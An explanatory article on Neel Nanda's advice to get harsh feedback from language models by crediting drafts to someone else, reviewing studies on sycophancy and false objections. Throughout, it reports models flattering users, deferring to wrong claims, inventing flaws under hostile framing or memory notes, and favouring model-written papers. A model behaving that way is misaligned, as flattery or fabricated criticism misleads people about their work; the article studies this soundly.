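# Neel Nanda's advice to ask language models for harsh criticism of drafts

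## What does Nanda advise, and how far does he trust it?

People often ask AI systems called language models (LLMs), such as Claude, Gemini and GPT, to comment on drafts, and the comments tend to be too kind. In 2025 the AI researcher Neel Nanda advised newcomers to his field to get round this by telling the model that someone else wrote the work, often with a hint that the work is bad. He calls such a request an "anti-sycophancy prompt".

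Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to agree with, praise or spare the user at the expense of accuracy. It probably comes partly from training. Companies commonly adjust a model using people's judgments of its answers, and people may prefer an answer that matches their beliefs over a true one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues investigated this explanation and found consistent sycophancy in five leading assistants. A user who pastes in an essay and adds "I wrote this" hints to the model that praise would be welcome.

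Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and, according to *About Me*, previously worked at Anthropic. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of AI models through their internal workings, whereas most machine learning research looks only at their inputs and outputs. Researchers in the field long hoped to reverse-engineer whole models. Nanda's team has moved away from that goal towards work with more direct uses, as he and his colleagues explained in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

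Nanda is also a mentor at MATS, a nonprofit that pays fellows a stipend for twelve weeks of AI safety research under mentors from AI companies and research groups. He has about 50 alumni, according to MATS's profile *Neel Nanda*.

Those 50 had a mentor, which most newcomers lack. Nanda says a good mentor red-teams a student's results, deliberately looking for ways a claim or plan could be wrong. The mentor catches flaws that the student is too close to the work to see, knows which comparisons a sceptical reader will demand, and presses the student to drop an unpromising project. When Nanda began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made.

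Few people can get such check-ins. For his autumn 2025 intake, Nanda planned to take about 32 applicants into a five-week online phase and about eight of them into the full programme, where each pair would get an hour and a half of his time a week. He tells people who email him asking for mentoring to apply. A person learning alone can easily find papers, tutorials and cheap computing power, but has nobody whose job is to tell them when their result is wrong. An LLM is the obvious substitute, but it is not much use for finding errors if it flatters the user.

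### Two framings in one prompt

Nanda gave the advice in a long guide for newcomers, last updated on 2 September 2025, and in an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. The interview was recorded on 21 July, according to host Rob Wiblin's summary of the episode. In both, Nanda argues that models hold back from criticising the user, so the user should word the request to make criticism "the sycophantic thing to do". The model still tends to please the user, but the wording changes which kind of answer would do so.

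His sample prompts do this in different ways, which are easier to see side by side:

| Nanda's wording | Who wrote the work? | What does the user think of it? |
|---|---|---|
| "A friend wrote this explanation and asked for brutally honest feedback" | A friend | No opinion given; the friend wants severity |
| "I saw someone claiming this, but it seems pretty dumb to me" | A stranger | It is probably wrong |
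| "Some moron wrote this thing, and I find this really annoying" | A stranger, whom the user insults | It is bad |
| "I think there's a bunch of flaws in this" | Not stated | It is faulty |

These prompts use two kinds of framing. In third-party framing, the user tells the model that someone else wrote the work. In hostile framing, the user tells the model that they dislike the work or want it attacked. The "dumb" and "moron" prompts use both. The friend prompt is mostly third-party framing, though its request for brutality adds some hostility, and the user also says that the friend will take offence at anything milder. The last prompt in the table uses only hostile framing.

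Nanda does not separate third-party framing from hostile framing, and describes the whole method as pretending that someone else wrote the thing. But the two should produce different results on a good draft. Third-party framing removes a reason to be gentle, and the model can still answer that the stranger's essay is fine without disappointing anyone in the conversation. Under hostile framing, that answer would contradict the user, which a sycophantic model avoids doing. Hostile framing should therefore carry more risk of false objections, meaning flaws that the model claims to find but the work does not have. Nanda's stated principle, that pleasing the user should require criticism, describes hostile framing better than it describes a plain change of author.

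Nanda warned that models can be brutal about work in which the writer is emotionally invested. When he asked for feedback on a blog post, the response included sections headed "Slight Smugness" and "Air of Arrogance". Wiblin had found it hard to stop models flattering him, but now worried that the trick might work too well. Nanda replied that the user can soften the prompt. The harshest version is "I hate this guy". A milder one presents the writer as a friend who wants brutal honesty. In the mildest, which Wiblin thought he might use, the user wants to be "sensitive to their feelings" while helping the writer grow, and asks the model to draft a kind reply.

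All three versions tell the model that someone else wrote the work. They differ only in hostility, so the milder ones put less pressure on the model to find fault. The most hostile version is also odd because it directs the hatred at the author. "I hate this guy" doesn't mean that his argument is weak, although a sycophantic model could easily take it that way.

### What he uses it for

Nanda suggests the prompts for several jobs, and these differ in how easily the user can check what comes back.

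Nanda's easiest piece of advice to check is probably an exercise for the first month of study. The learner explains a core technique to an LLM in their own words, such as the linear probe (a simple classifier that tests whether a model's internal activations encode some concept). They include a survey of the field's methods in the conversation so the LLM can compare the explanation with it. The learner presents the explanation as someone else's claim that "seems pretty off to me", asks for help telling that person what they missed, then revises it and tries again until it is right. Nanda recommends the same routine for papers instead of the usual request for a summary, which he says leaves readers unable to tell whether they have understood anything.

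The instruction to keep going until everything is right has a small problem. Hostile framing encourages a model to keep finding faults after the real ones have been fixed, so waiting for it to find none is a poor way to decide when to stop. The learner can at least check the model's corrections against the survey.

Nanda also uses the prompts to check facts. The user copies one model's answer into a second model, ideally from a different company, and says that a friend sent it and that it looks "kind of sus" (suspicious). The user really didn't write the answer, so any extra severity has to come mainly from the hostile framing rather than the pretence about authorship. Nanda thinks this can be much more accurate than asking once. He adds that a clean verdict from the second model doesn't prove the answer right, and that nobody should rely on the method for high-stakes questions such as medical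 ones. In the guide, he suggests a harsh second opinion for readers who worry that a model has invented things about a paper, but admits that he often doesn't bother because the best models have become pretty good.

Research arguments are harder to check this way. Nanda wants newcomers to treat every result as false until they have tried seriously to break it. Before testing a hypothesis, they should spend five minutes listing ways it could be false, or write the best possible case for it and see where the case feels weak. They can also give the argument to an LLM and present it as the work of a friend who wants brutal feedback, though he writes that "it probably won't work, but might be helpful". The researcher then has to turn any objections into experiments. Elsewhere in the guide, he recommends imagining an obnoxious sceptic and asking what evidence would leave that person without an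 argument. This resembles hostile framing, except that the researcher comes up with the criticism instead of the model.

Nanda finds LLMs very helpful for the last job, feedback on writing, especially for someone new to the style of academic papers. He reminds readers to use an anti-sycophancy prompt when they ask for it. A model can also help with brainstorming or produce a rough draft to get past writer's block, but he does not want it to do the writing itself, because he thinks readers can often tell when a machine wrote the text.

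### How far he trusts the answers

Nanda told Wiblin that harsh prompting is "very effective". Six weeks later, in the guide, he expected it to fail at red-teaming an argument. The two remarks are compatible because they concern different tasks. A model needs no special knowledge to notice that a blog post sounds smug, but it may need to know how experiments of a given kind usually go wrong to find the flaw in one, and rewording the prompt does not obviously provide that knowledge.

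"Effective" is also used loosely in the interview. The headings about smugness show that the prompt got the model to criticize the post, but not that the post was smug, and Nanda did not tell Wiblin whether he agreed with them. He offers the method from his own experience and gives no count of how many objections turned out to be right.

Nanda expects some of the criticisms to be wrong. When he described asking a second model to find the flaws in an answer, he said that it might find too many, and Wiblin said more bluntly that the model "hallucinates errors". Nanda called this the right problem to have. That preference is defensible if the user can easily dismiss bad objections, as an experienced researcher often can. It suits the newcomers he is advising less well, because they may not be able to tell a false objection from a real one and could spend a week fixing something that didn't need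 it. He conceded in the same exchange that none of this is perfectly reliable.

Nanda thinks LLMs often beat novices but struggle to beat experts. In the interview he compared them to "not-very-competent interns", who can be useful even if one doesn't believe everything they say. This supports the method for beginners, since even a mediocre critic may know more than they do, but the argument weakens as the user improves. Once someone has an original result to defend, the relevant comparison is with an expert reviewer, and Nanda is not confident that an LLM can match one.

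Nanda wrote that he expected his section on LLMs to go out of date fast. It recommended Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.1 Opus and GPT-5 Thinking, which their makers have since replaced. Newer models may be better critics, which would make his doubts about red-teaming too pessimistic, or they may flatter less by default, which would make his trick for getting harsh criticism less necessary.

For unclear writing, Nanda mainly recommends feedback from human readers who have enough research context to engage with the work and are willing to be substantially negative. Researchers who have spent months on a project cannot see how little of it a reader will follow, and he tells them to assume that they are making this mistake. An anti-sycophancy prompt addresses only the willingness to be negative. The user can supply some of the context by pasting in the relevant papers, which Nanda recommends for LLM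 use in general.

Nanda's advice a few months earlier did not include asking a model for harsh criticism. His May 2025 post, *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, suggests using LLMs to search the literature, condense research notes, teach basic statistics and produce a throwaway first draft for a writer who is stuck. It says a good deal about red-teaming, including the exercise of assuming that one has made a mistake and asking what it is, but the critics are the researchers themselves, their mentors and more experienced colleagues. It advises writers without a mentor to swap drafts with someone else who is working on a paper. Nanda told Wiblin in July that he had set out to become a heavy user of LLMs only "a few months ago", so the harsh prompts may have been a recent habit when he recommended them.

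His call for MATS applicants that summer, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, sets a task of about 12 hours on a research problem, followed by a write-up, and points applicants to advice on "how to use LLMs for research". MATS itself forbids applicants to use LLMs to write any part of an application unless a particular form or test permits it, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. The ban concerns writing, but MATS also says it monitors for LLM use and may disqualify people over it, so it would be sensible to ask MATS before giving an LLM a draft application to criticise.

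## Does saying that someone else wrote the draft stop the flattery?

Saying that someone else wrote the draft probably reduces the flattery, though most of the evidence comes from experiments on opinions and factual questions, not drafts. Nanda's more hostile prompts replace the bias toward praise with a bias toward criticism.

An ideal reviewer would make the same comments on an essay whoever sent it. An LLM bases its reply on everything in the conversation, so the words "I wrote this" can affect its comments, as the essay does. How much those words matter depends largely on the model's training.

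### How training produces flattery

Companies usually train an assistant first to predict text, then to imitate good answers to requests. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict which one they will choose. The company then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score highly with the preference model. This last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can strengthen any habit that raises the scores, including flattery.

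In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers by features such as truthfulness and politeness, then used the labels to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. When a user stated a misconception, the preference model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with them above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

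Training can enlarge a small bias of this kind. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Itai Shapira and two co-authors that RLHF amplifies sycophancy through a covariance. If answers that endorse the user's belief tend to score well, training the model to score highly also trains it to agree, even if nobody rewards agreement deliberately.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, observed part of this process in four open models with published versions from different stages of training. The prompts were about personal choices, such as whether Luna is the better name for a cat. In some of them, the user first said they had settled on Luna. In all four models, this statement raised agreement more after the later stages of training than before them. In OLMo 3.1 32B, its effect on agreement grew from 19 to 42 percentage points during a stage that trains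 the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

The 19 points were there before that stage, so preference training is not the only cause. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of its reinforcement learning. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that in Google's PaLM models, sycophancy on questions without a correct answer increased with model size and with training to follow instructions.

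### One text and four claims about it

Sharma and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to Nanda's advice. They asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on maths solutions, poems and short arguments. They started with a plain request, then added a sentence in which the user said that they really liked the text, really disliked it, wrote it or did not write it. GPT-4 then compared each comment on the expanded requests with the comment on the plain one and chose the more positive.

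The assistants were more positive about a text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. For example, Claude 2 reviewed an argument that the sun looks white from space because sunlight contains all the visible colours. It called this a strong scientific argument when the user claimed to like it, but when the user claimed to dislike it, Claude 2 objected that sunlight does not contain a true mix of all visible wavelengths. The argument was sound, and the user's stated dislike had led Claude 2 to make a false objection.

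The sentence "I did not write the argument" is the most relevant here because it is third-party framing without hostility. Sharma and colleagues counted it as a sign that the user disliked the text, combined it with the "dislike" sentence in their overall score, and did not discuss its effect separately. Their result therefore supports hostile framing as a way to get harsher comments, but is weaker evidence about simply saying that someone else wrote the draft. Nanda's version also differs a little from theirs because it says a friend wrote the draft, and the model may be kind to the friend instead.

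Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, later ran the feedback test on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Before the conversation, they added either a gentle or a firm message. In the gentle one, they told the model to avoid being overly agreeable and to point out errors gently. In the firm one, they told it to put truthfulness above the user's approval and to name flawed assumptions and missing evidence. Both are plain instructions, unlike Nanda's prompts. The table gives average feedback positivity, which Sharma and colleagues define as the percentage of texts that get a more positive comment than they do with a plain request.

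| Model | No added message | Gentle message | Firm message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.4 | 25.3 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2 | 29.1 | 21.4 |

Both messages made the comments less positive, though neither worked better on both models. As a control, Shapira and colleagues deleted 1,000 of each model's weights at random. This alone moved the averages by about four or five points, so small differences in the table mean little.

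The drop shows less praise, but not necessarily less sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues do not state which claims by the user went into the average. If it included both liking and disliking, the two effects would partly cancel, and even a very sycophantic model could score near 50. The gentle message also lowered Llama's accuracy on a broad exam of academic subjects from 57.0% to 35.9%. They did not repeat the feedback test on the newer commercial models used elsewhere in the paper, so the result is weak evidence of how current assistants treat "I wrote this".

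### Does it matter whose claim it is?

Factual questions test third-party framing more cleanly, because the experimenter knows the right answer. But they measure whether the model accepts a wrong claim, not how it comments on a draft.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong opinion about the answer. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. Agreement was 13.6% higher on average when the opinion came in the first person ("I believe") than when the prompt reported what somebody else believed. The user's claimed expertise made almost no difference. Inside one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a preference for the correct answer emerged in the later layers when the prompt was neutral, but it never became strong when the prompt included the user's wrong opinion.

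Shapira and colleagues found a similar difference in newer models. Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 accepted an unsupported wrong answer more often from the user than from a friend or a stranger, but far more often still from an expert or a textbook. Someone who follows Nanda's advice should therefore invent an author without credentials. Saying that a famous professor wrote the draft would probably replace the bias toward the user with a bias toward experts.

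*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models and found that they were also sensitive to the source of an opinion. Among outside sources, another AI had the least influence. That suits Nanda's routine of giving one model's answer to a second model for checking, since the user can truthfully say that an AI wrote it. The most influential wording was "we think", which presents the opinion as shared between the user and the model. When the opinion was wrong, this wording lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28%, while crediting the same opinion to an expert lowered it by 16 points.

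These results fit the idea that a model gives extra weight to the user's claims, but a tendency to seek approval may not be the reason. In some trials, Shapira and colleagues told models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. The user's wrong opinion still swayed the models about as much. The researchers conclude that models treat an opinion in the prompt partly as evidence and give it more weight than it deserves. If so, saying "it seems pretty dumb to me" about a factual claim works partly by giving the model bad evidence that the claim is false.

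Flattery of authors may have a different cause inside the model from deference on factual questions. Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights in each model that supported factual deference, and set them to zero. Llama then gave in to the user on 37.5% of questions instead of 57.4%, but its feedback positivity hardly changed, from 49.4 to 49.9. The factual experiments are therefore weaker support for Nanda's advice than they first appear.

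### Asking a question instead

Dubois and colleagues, who work at a UK government institute that tests AI systems, varied the wording of a request more systematically. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements, varying how certain the user sounded, whether the statement said "I believe" or "the user believes", and whether it affirmed or denied the point. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to every statement, and two models scored the replies for signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and excessive agreement.

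Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the graders' scale. Scores were higher for beliefs than for plain statements, and highest for convictions. They were also higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes". Most replies were still not very sycophantic, with a median score of 1 out of 15.

Dubois and colleagues then tried several ways of reducing sycophancy. The numbers below are reductions on the scale of their statistical model. They come from two separate experiments, so they are only roughly comparable.

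| Change | Reduction in sycophancy |
|---|---|
| The model rewrites "I believe" as "the user believes" | 0.23 |
| An instruction tells the model not to be sycophantic | 0.62 in one experiment, 0.69 in the other |
| The model rewrites the statement as a question before answering | 0.97 |
| A separate model rewrites it, and the answering model receives only the question | 1.68 |

The most effective method hid the user's opinion from the model that answered. The least effective was changing the grammatical person. That result is only weak evidence against Nanda's advice, because "the user believes" still tells the model what the user thinks, unlike saying that a stranger wrote the work. The prompts concerned hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and none asked for comments on a draft.

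Other experiments also show that the user's apparent wishes matter. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, presented the same social situations to nine open models in eight wordings. The models often sided with the user more when the user asked for reassurance or expressed distress, and tended to do so less when told to judge independently. A writer who mentions being nervous about a draft will probably get gentler comments. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, found that an explicit instruction against sycophancy helped moderately and sometimes backfired. They got sycophancy close to zero in six models by having each model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite.

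### Removing the bias or reversing it

A simple equation makes the difference between Nanda's two framings clearer. Suppose that the tone of the feedback is

tone = *m* + *s* × *a*

where *m* is the tone that the draft deserves in the model's judgment, *s* is the strength of the model's sycophancy, and *a* is the attitude to the draft that the model infers from the user. "I wrote this" makes *a* positive. Third-party framing moves it towards zero, which leaves the model's own judgment. Hostile framing makes it negative, so the feedback is again biased by *s* × *a*, in the other direction. Real models are messier than this, but the equation explains why a harsh reply to "some moron wrote this" is weak evidence that the draft is bad.

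Most of Nanda's sample prompts go against the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary, which advises users to ask whether something is true instead of stating a belief. "I think there's a bunch of flaws in this" is a first-person belief, and "some moron wrote this thing" is closer to a conviction. Both kinds of wording increased sycophancy in the institute's experiment, and Nanda relies on that effect to get harsh criticism. His friend prompt is closer to the institute's advice, even though it asks for brutality.

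The two pieces of advice serve different purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a draft is good should ask neutrally, because hostile framing encourages the model to condemn the draft regardless of its quality. A negative bias is more acceptable when the person wants a long list of possible faults and can check each one.

Saying that someone else wrote the draft may still help when the question is neutral. People often ask for comments on their own work, so a model could infer from a bare request that the user is the author. Asking "Someone sent me this draft. What are its main strengths and weaknesses?" removes that hint without suggesting that the user dislikes the draft. The closest test of this wording is still the one Sharma and colleagues ran on 2023 assistants.

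### What happens as models flatter less?

In the equation, both framings lose their effect as *s* approaches zero. Models have made some progress in that direction. In Dubois and colleagues' study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were considerably less sycophantic than the older GPT-4o. If the trend continues, third-party framing will become unnecessary but harmless, and hostile framing will no longer make the criticism more severe.

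Parikh's results for 106 models suggest that many newer models resist a leading question but still defer to the user's preference. When the user asked "Luna is the better choice, right?", older models tended to agree more than when the user asked neutrally, while many newer ones agreed less, as if they had overcorrected. But when the user said that they had settled on Luna and then asked the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often in response to "right?" and 48 points more often when the user said they had settled on Luna.

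Hostile framing probably still works on such models, because it states an attitude plainly. But its effect could depend on the exact wording, and a phrase that a model was trained to resist might even lead it to defend a bad draft. This is a guess, because Parikh tested approval of everyday choices, not contempt for someone's writing. A user can check a particular model by submitting the same draft in two fresh conversations, once with praise and once with contempt. If the main criticisms stay the same, the user doesn't need hostile framing with that model.

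## Is harsher criticism more accurate, and does it improve the work?

Harsher criticism tends to contain more objections, and the evidence so far suggests that a smaller share of them are right. It may still help a writer who can check each objection. There is little evidence that it leads to better work, and an experiment with 198 people found no detectable difference in their final emails.

Besides making false objections, a critic can fail to mention real flaws. Flattery mostly causes this second error, which is the one Nanda wants to prevent.

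Suppose a model rates each passage for how likely it is to be wrong, and objects when the rating passes some threshold. A harsh prompt may simply lower the threshold. The model then misses fewer flaws but also objects to more passages that are fine. Both errors become less common only if the ratings improve, for example because the model redoes the arithmetic or reads the cited paper. Real models don't work this neatly, but a prompt can change how readily a model objects without changing how well it tells good passages from bad.

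A judge's strictness should matter least when the right answer is obvious. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models marked answers as correct or incorrect using the reference answer. Telling the best of these judges to play a strict character, a lenient one or one of four others changed their accuracy by at most 0.55%. A research draft has no answer key, so strictness could reduce accuracy more there.

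### Notes that ask for criticism

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of false objections. It studies persistent memory, the notes or past chats that a model carries into later conversations with the same user. In one experiment, a user described a setback, such as a failed exam, that uncritical feedback had caused, and complained that people had reassured them instead of correcting them. The model wrote a note about this. In a new conversation with the note loaded, the user asked for brief comments on an argument and added "I wrote the argument".

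The test used 40 arguments that two models had independently judged sound. Without a note, none of the five Claude models asserted a flaw in more than 4% of them. With the notes, the rate rose to 64.5% for Sonnet 5, 60.5% for Opus 4.7, 53.9% for Fable 5 and 45.8% for Opus 4.8. These figures leave out replies that only raised a doubt.

The false objections could sound convincing. One argument proposed serving existing and new customers at the same time instead of treating the two as a binary choice. Without a note, Opus 4.7 did not call the argument flawed in any of ten replies, and it praised the writer for rejecting a false dichotomy. With notes, it called the argument flawed in all ten replies, and in one it called the same move a straw man because nobody had proposed a binary choice.

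All five models also gave lower marks to correct proofs from mathematical olympiads. When Opus 4.7 had to choose between two poems and the user had written the better one, it chose the user's poem 24% of the time, down from 55% and below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Notes from users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect. Opus 4.7 missed the error in 21.8% of incorrect maths solutions, up from 15.6%, and Sonnet 5 preferred the user's weaker poem 84% of the time, up from 52.5%. On arguments, though, the kindness notes did much less harm than the criticism notes. They raised Fable 5's rate of missed fallacies by about 5 percentage points, while the criticism notes raised its rate of false objections by about 50 points.

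This experiment tested stored notes, not a single harsh prompt. About 92% of the notes about criticism contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work, such as "Do NOT round up, hand-wave, or skip justification". Nanda's hostile prompts contain no such rule, but unlike the notes, they express a low opinion of the particular draft. It isn't obvious whether the rule or the low opinion has the larger effect. The users in the experiment also claimed the work as their own, whereas Nanda tells people to credit it to someone else. And the effect may depend on who made the model, since the notes increased false objections only slightly in OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

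### How much is an objection worth?

The Fable 5 figures show what such a change would mean for a writer. Let *p* be the share of arguments that are flawed, *c* the share of flawed arguments that the model flags, and *f* the share of sound arguments that it flags by mistake. Then

share of flagged arguments that are really flawed = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 arguments are flawed. Without notes, Fable 5 caught about 81% of fallacies. Liang and colleagues did not measure how many it caught with the notes about criticism, so the right-hand column below assumes it caught every one.

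| | Without notes | With notes about criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed arguments flagged, out of 300 | 244 | at most 300 |
| Sound arguments flagged, out of 700 | at most 28 | 377 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 90% or more | at most 44% |

Even on this generous assumption, the notes lead to only 56 more caught flaws and about 350 more false objections, or roughly six false objections for each additional flaw caught. This calculation is an illustration, because the two rates come from different test sets and the 30% is invented.

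The answer also depends heavily on the quality of the drafts. If 70% of the arguments were flawed, up to 81% of the flags would be right even with the notes. A harsh critic is therefore less misleading about weak work than about good work, but writers usually ask for criticism because they don't know how good their draft is.

### Tests closer to a single prompt

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated Sharma and colleagues' feedback test on GPT-5.4-mini. Unlike Sharma's team, they reported results for each sentence separately. The table shows how often each sentence led to more positive comments than a plain request did, excluding ties. A sentence with no effect would score about 50%.

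| What the user added | More positive than a plain request |
|---|---|
| "I really like" the text | 94.7% |
| "I wrote" it | 79.5% |
| "I did not write" it | 45.6% |
| "I really dislike" it | 2.2% |

Third-party framing hardly changed the tone compared with a plain request, so its main benefit on this model may be that the user avoids saying "I wrote this". Hostile framing made nearly every comment more negative, but Naveed and Fain measured tone, not accuracy.

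Computer programs allow a better test of accuracy, because a program either meets its specification or doesn't. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models correct and faulty versions of more than 700 programs. In the simplest prompt, they asked only whether the program met its specification, and in the fullest, they told the model to explain and fix any fault it found. On one set of short Python tasks, the fullest prompt cut the number of faulty programs that GPT-4o accepted from 19 to almost none, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451.

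Claude 4.5 Sonnet showed a milder version of the same trade-off on another set of tasks. It accepted 0.6% of faulty programs instead of 2.4%, but rejected 36% of correct ones instead of 26%. The pattern did not hold for every model and prompt, and all five models are now old. Still, the prompts contained no hostility, so merely asking for an explanation and a repair can make a model more likely to find fault. Nearly half of the mistaken rejections were for a supposed error in the program's logic, often without an example of the program failing. Another 14% were based on a requirement that wasn't in the specification.

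Instructions against sycophancy can have a similar drawback on factual questions. According to *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), such an instruction often made models less likely to adopt a user's false belief. But it also changed about a fifth of DeepSeek's and Doubao's answers from correct to uncertain when the models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

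*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) tested whether models could find limitations that a paper's authors had not acknowledged, and models did better when told to play a sceptic. The answer key came from peer reviews and from later papers that criticised the work. Given a plain request, a model found 18.6% of the known limitations, and 14.4% of its objections matched one. A model playing a single sceptic found 32.6%, and 22.5% of its objections matched. Both figures improved, so the sceptic did more than object more readily. However, its prompt also told it to reason step by step, which may explain much of the gain. The shares that matched are lower bounds, because an objection missing from the answer key could still be valid.

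The full Tree-of-Concerns system used five sceptics with different specialities. Another model defended the paper against each objection, which the sceptic then had to revise or withdraw. After a final review, 40.3% of the objections matched a known limitation, while coverage rose only a little, to 36.1%. Most of the improvement over the single sceptic came from fewer bad objections.

### Telling the model what to check

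Detailed instructions can also help without any change of tone. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors included wrong signs in equations, inconsistent numbers and misreported citations. Each model reviewed the papers under two prompts, a one-sentence request for a referee report and 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The table shows the percentage of planted errors each model found.

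| Model | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the prompt. With the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found more than five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro in both fields.

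Zubeldia and colleagues counted false objections to clean copies of the papers and found that the detailed prompt had a mixed effect. In machine learning, the share of objections that were clearly false rose for all three models, to between 11.5% and 22.7%. In astrophysics, it rose for Claude and fell for GPT-5.5. The increases were small compared with those in *The Memory Trap*, although the two studies counted differently.

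The rate of false objections also depended on the subject. Mathematical objections were the most likely to be wrong in this test, even though they look precise and authoritative. Across the stronger systems, adjudicators judged 30% of the mathematical objections false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, got a similar gain from a much shorter addition to the prompt. Two older open models found 12.1% of the errors planted in conference submissions after an ordinary request, and 22.2% after an instruction to cross-check the numbers, figures and references. Crediting a paper to a prestigious university didn't change its score or the number of errors found, so the deference to experts that other researchers saw on factual questions may not extend to reviews of whole papers.

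### What do models miss when they judge research?

Tests that use planted errors miss much of what matters in a review, including whether the question is worth asking and whether the evidence supports the main claim. Comparisons with human reviewers cover more of this, but human reviewers disagree with each other and make mistakes, so a model that differs from them is not always wrong.

Models often score weak papers too highly. Alharbi's human reviewers gave clear rejects an average score of 3.4 out of 10 and clear accepts 6.8. When the models saw only the text, they gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. A harsher prompt might lower that average to a sensible level, but if it just took two points off every paper, the scores still wouldn't separate good papers from bad ones.

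Leniency varies among newer models. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini inflated its ratings of weaker papers and agreed more closely with people about stronger ones. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) later compared 12 models and found that most rated papers higher than human reviewers did, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini rated them lower. Hostile framing would probably push those two models' ratings further from the human ones.

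In the same comparison, models flagged unclear writing 14 to 20 percentage points less often than people did. This fits Nanda's advice to get human readers for that problem. A model can follow a badly explained paper more easily than a tired human can, so it may miss the places where a reader would get lost.

Models also seem weaker than people at assessing a paper's framing and contribution. Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, compared human and LLM reviews of submissions to a 2025 machine learning conference. Human reviewers more often identified problems of this kind and asked questions that pointed towards a revision. The models gave more explicit arguments and drew more connections between parts of a paper, but a well-argued objection can still be about something minor. Yang, Thelwall and He also tried a prompt focused on what expert reviewers care about, such as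 the importance of the problem and whether the evidence supports the claims. It narrowed some of the gaps but mainly strengthened the models' existing habits.

Epoch AI, a research group, reported in November 2026 that recent models working on Epoch's own research tasks struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that every model it tested as a reviewer gave higher average scores to papers written by models than to papers written by people. If a writer lets a model rewrite a draft and then asks a model to judge it, the review may therefore be more favorable even if the draft hasn't improved.

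Some reviews get basic facts wrong, and harsher criticism wouldn't obviously fix that. Half of the reviews that Alharbi's models wrote without seeing any figures described the figures anyway. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), coding agents reviewed files of instructions for other agents and found less than 4% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. One file referred to a folder that didn't exist, and an agent listed the folder structure as a strength.

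### Does the work get better?

The best way to judge criticism would be to compare the work people produce after receiving it. Naveed and Fain did this with 198 people, who each wrote two short emails, one about a wrong delivery of headphones and one about noisy neighbours. Each person wrote a draft unaided, got feedback from GPT-5.4-mini at least twice and then revised. Some used an objective assistant, told to put accuracy above agreement. Others used the ordinary assistant or one of two flattering versions. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the emails from 0 to 5 without knowing which assistant the writer had used.

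Scores rose by about 0.3 points on average, with a gain of 0.34 for the objective assistant and 0.24 for the most flattering one. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, however, Naveed and Fain found no detectable difference in the final emails. People with the objective assistant added about 15 words to each email, compared with 7 for those with the mildly flattering one, so they did more work for no measurable benefit. But the results are uncertain enough that the objective assistant could be up to 0.18 points better than the ordinary one, which is more than half of the average gain.

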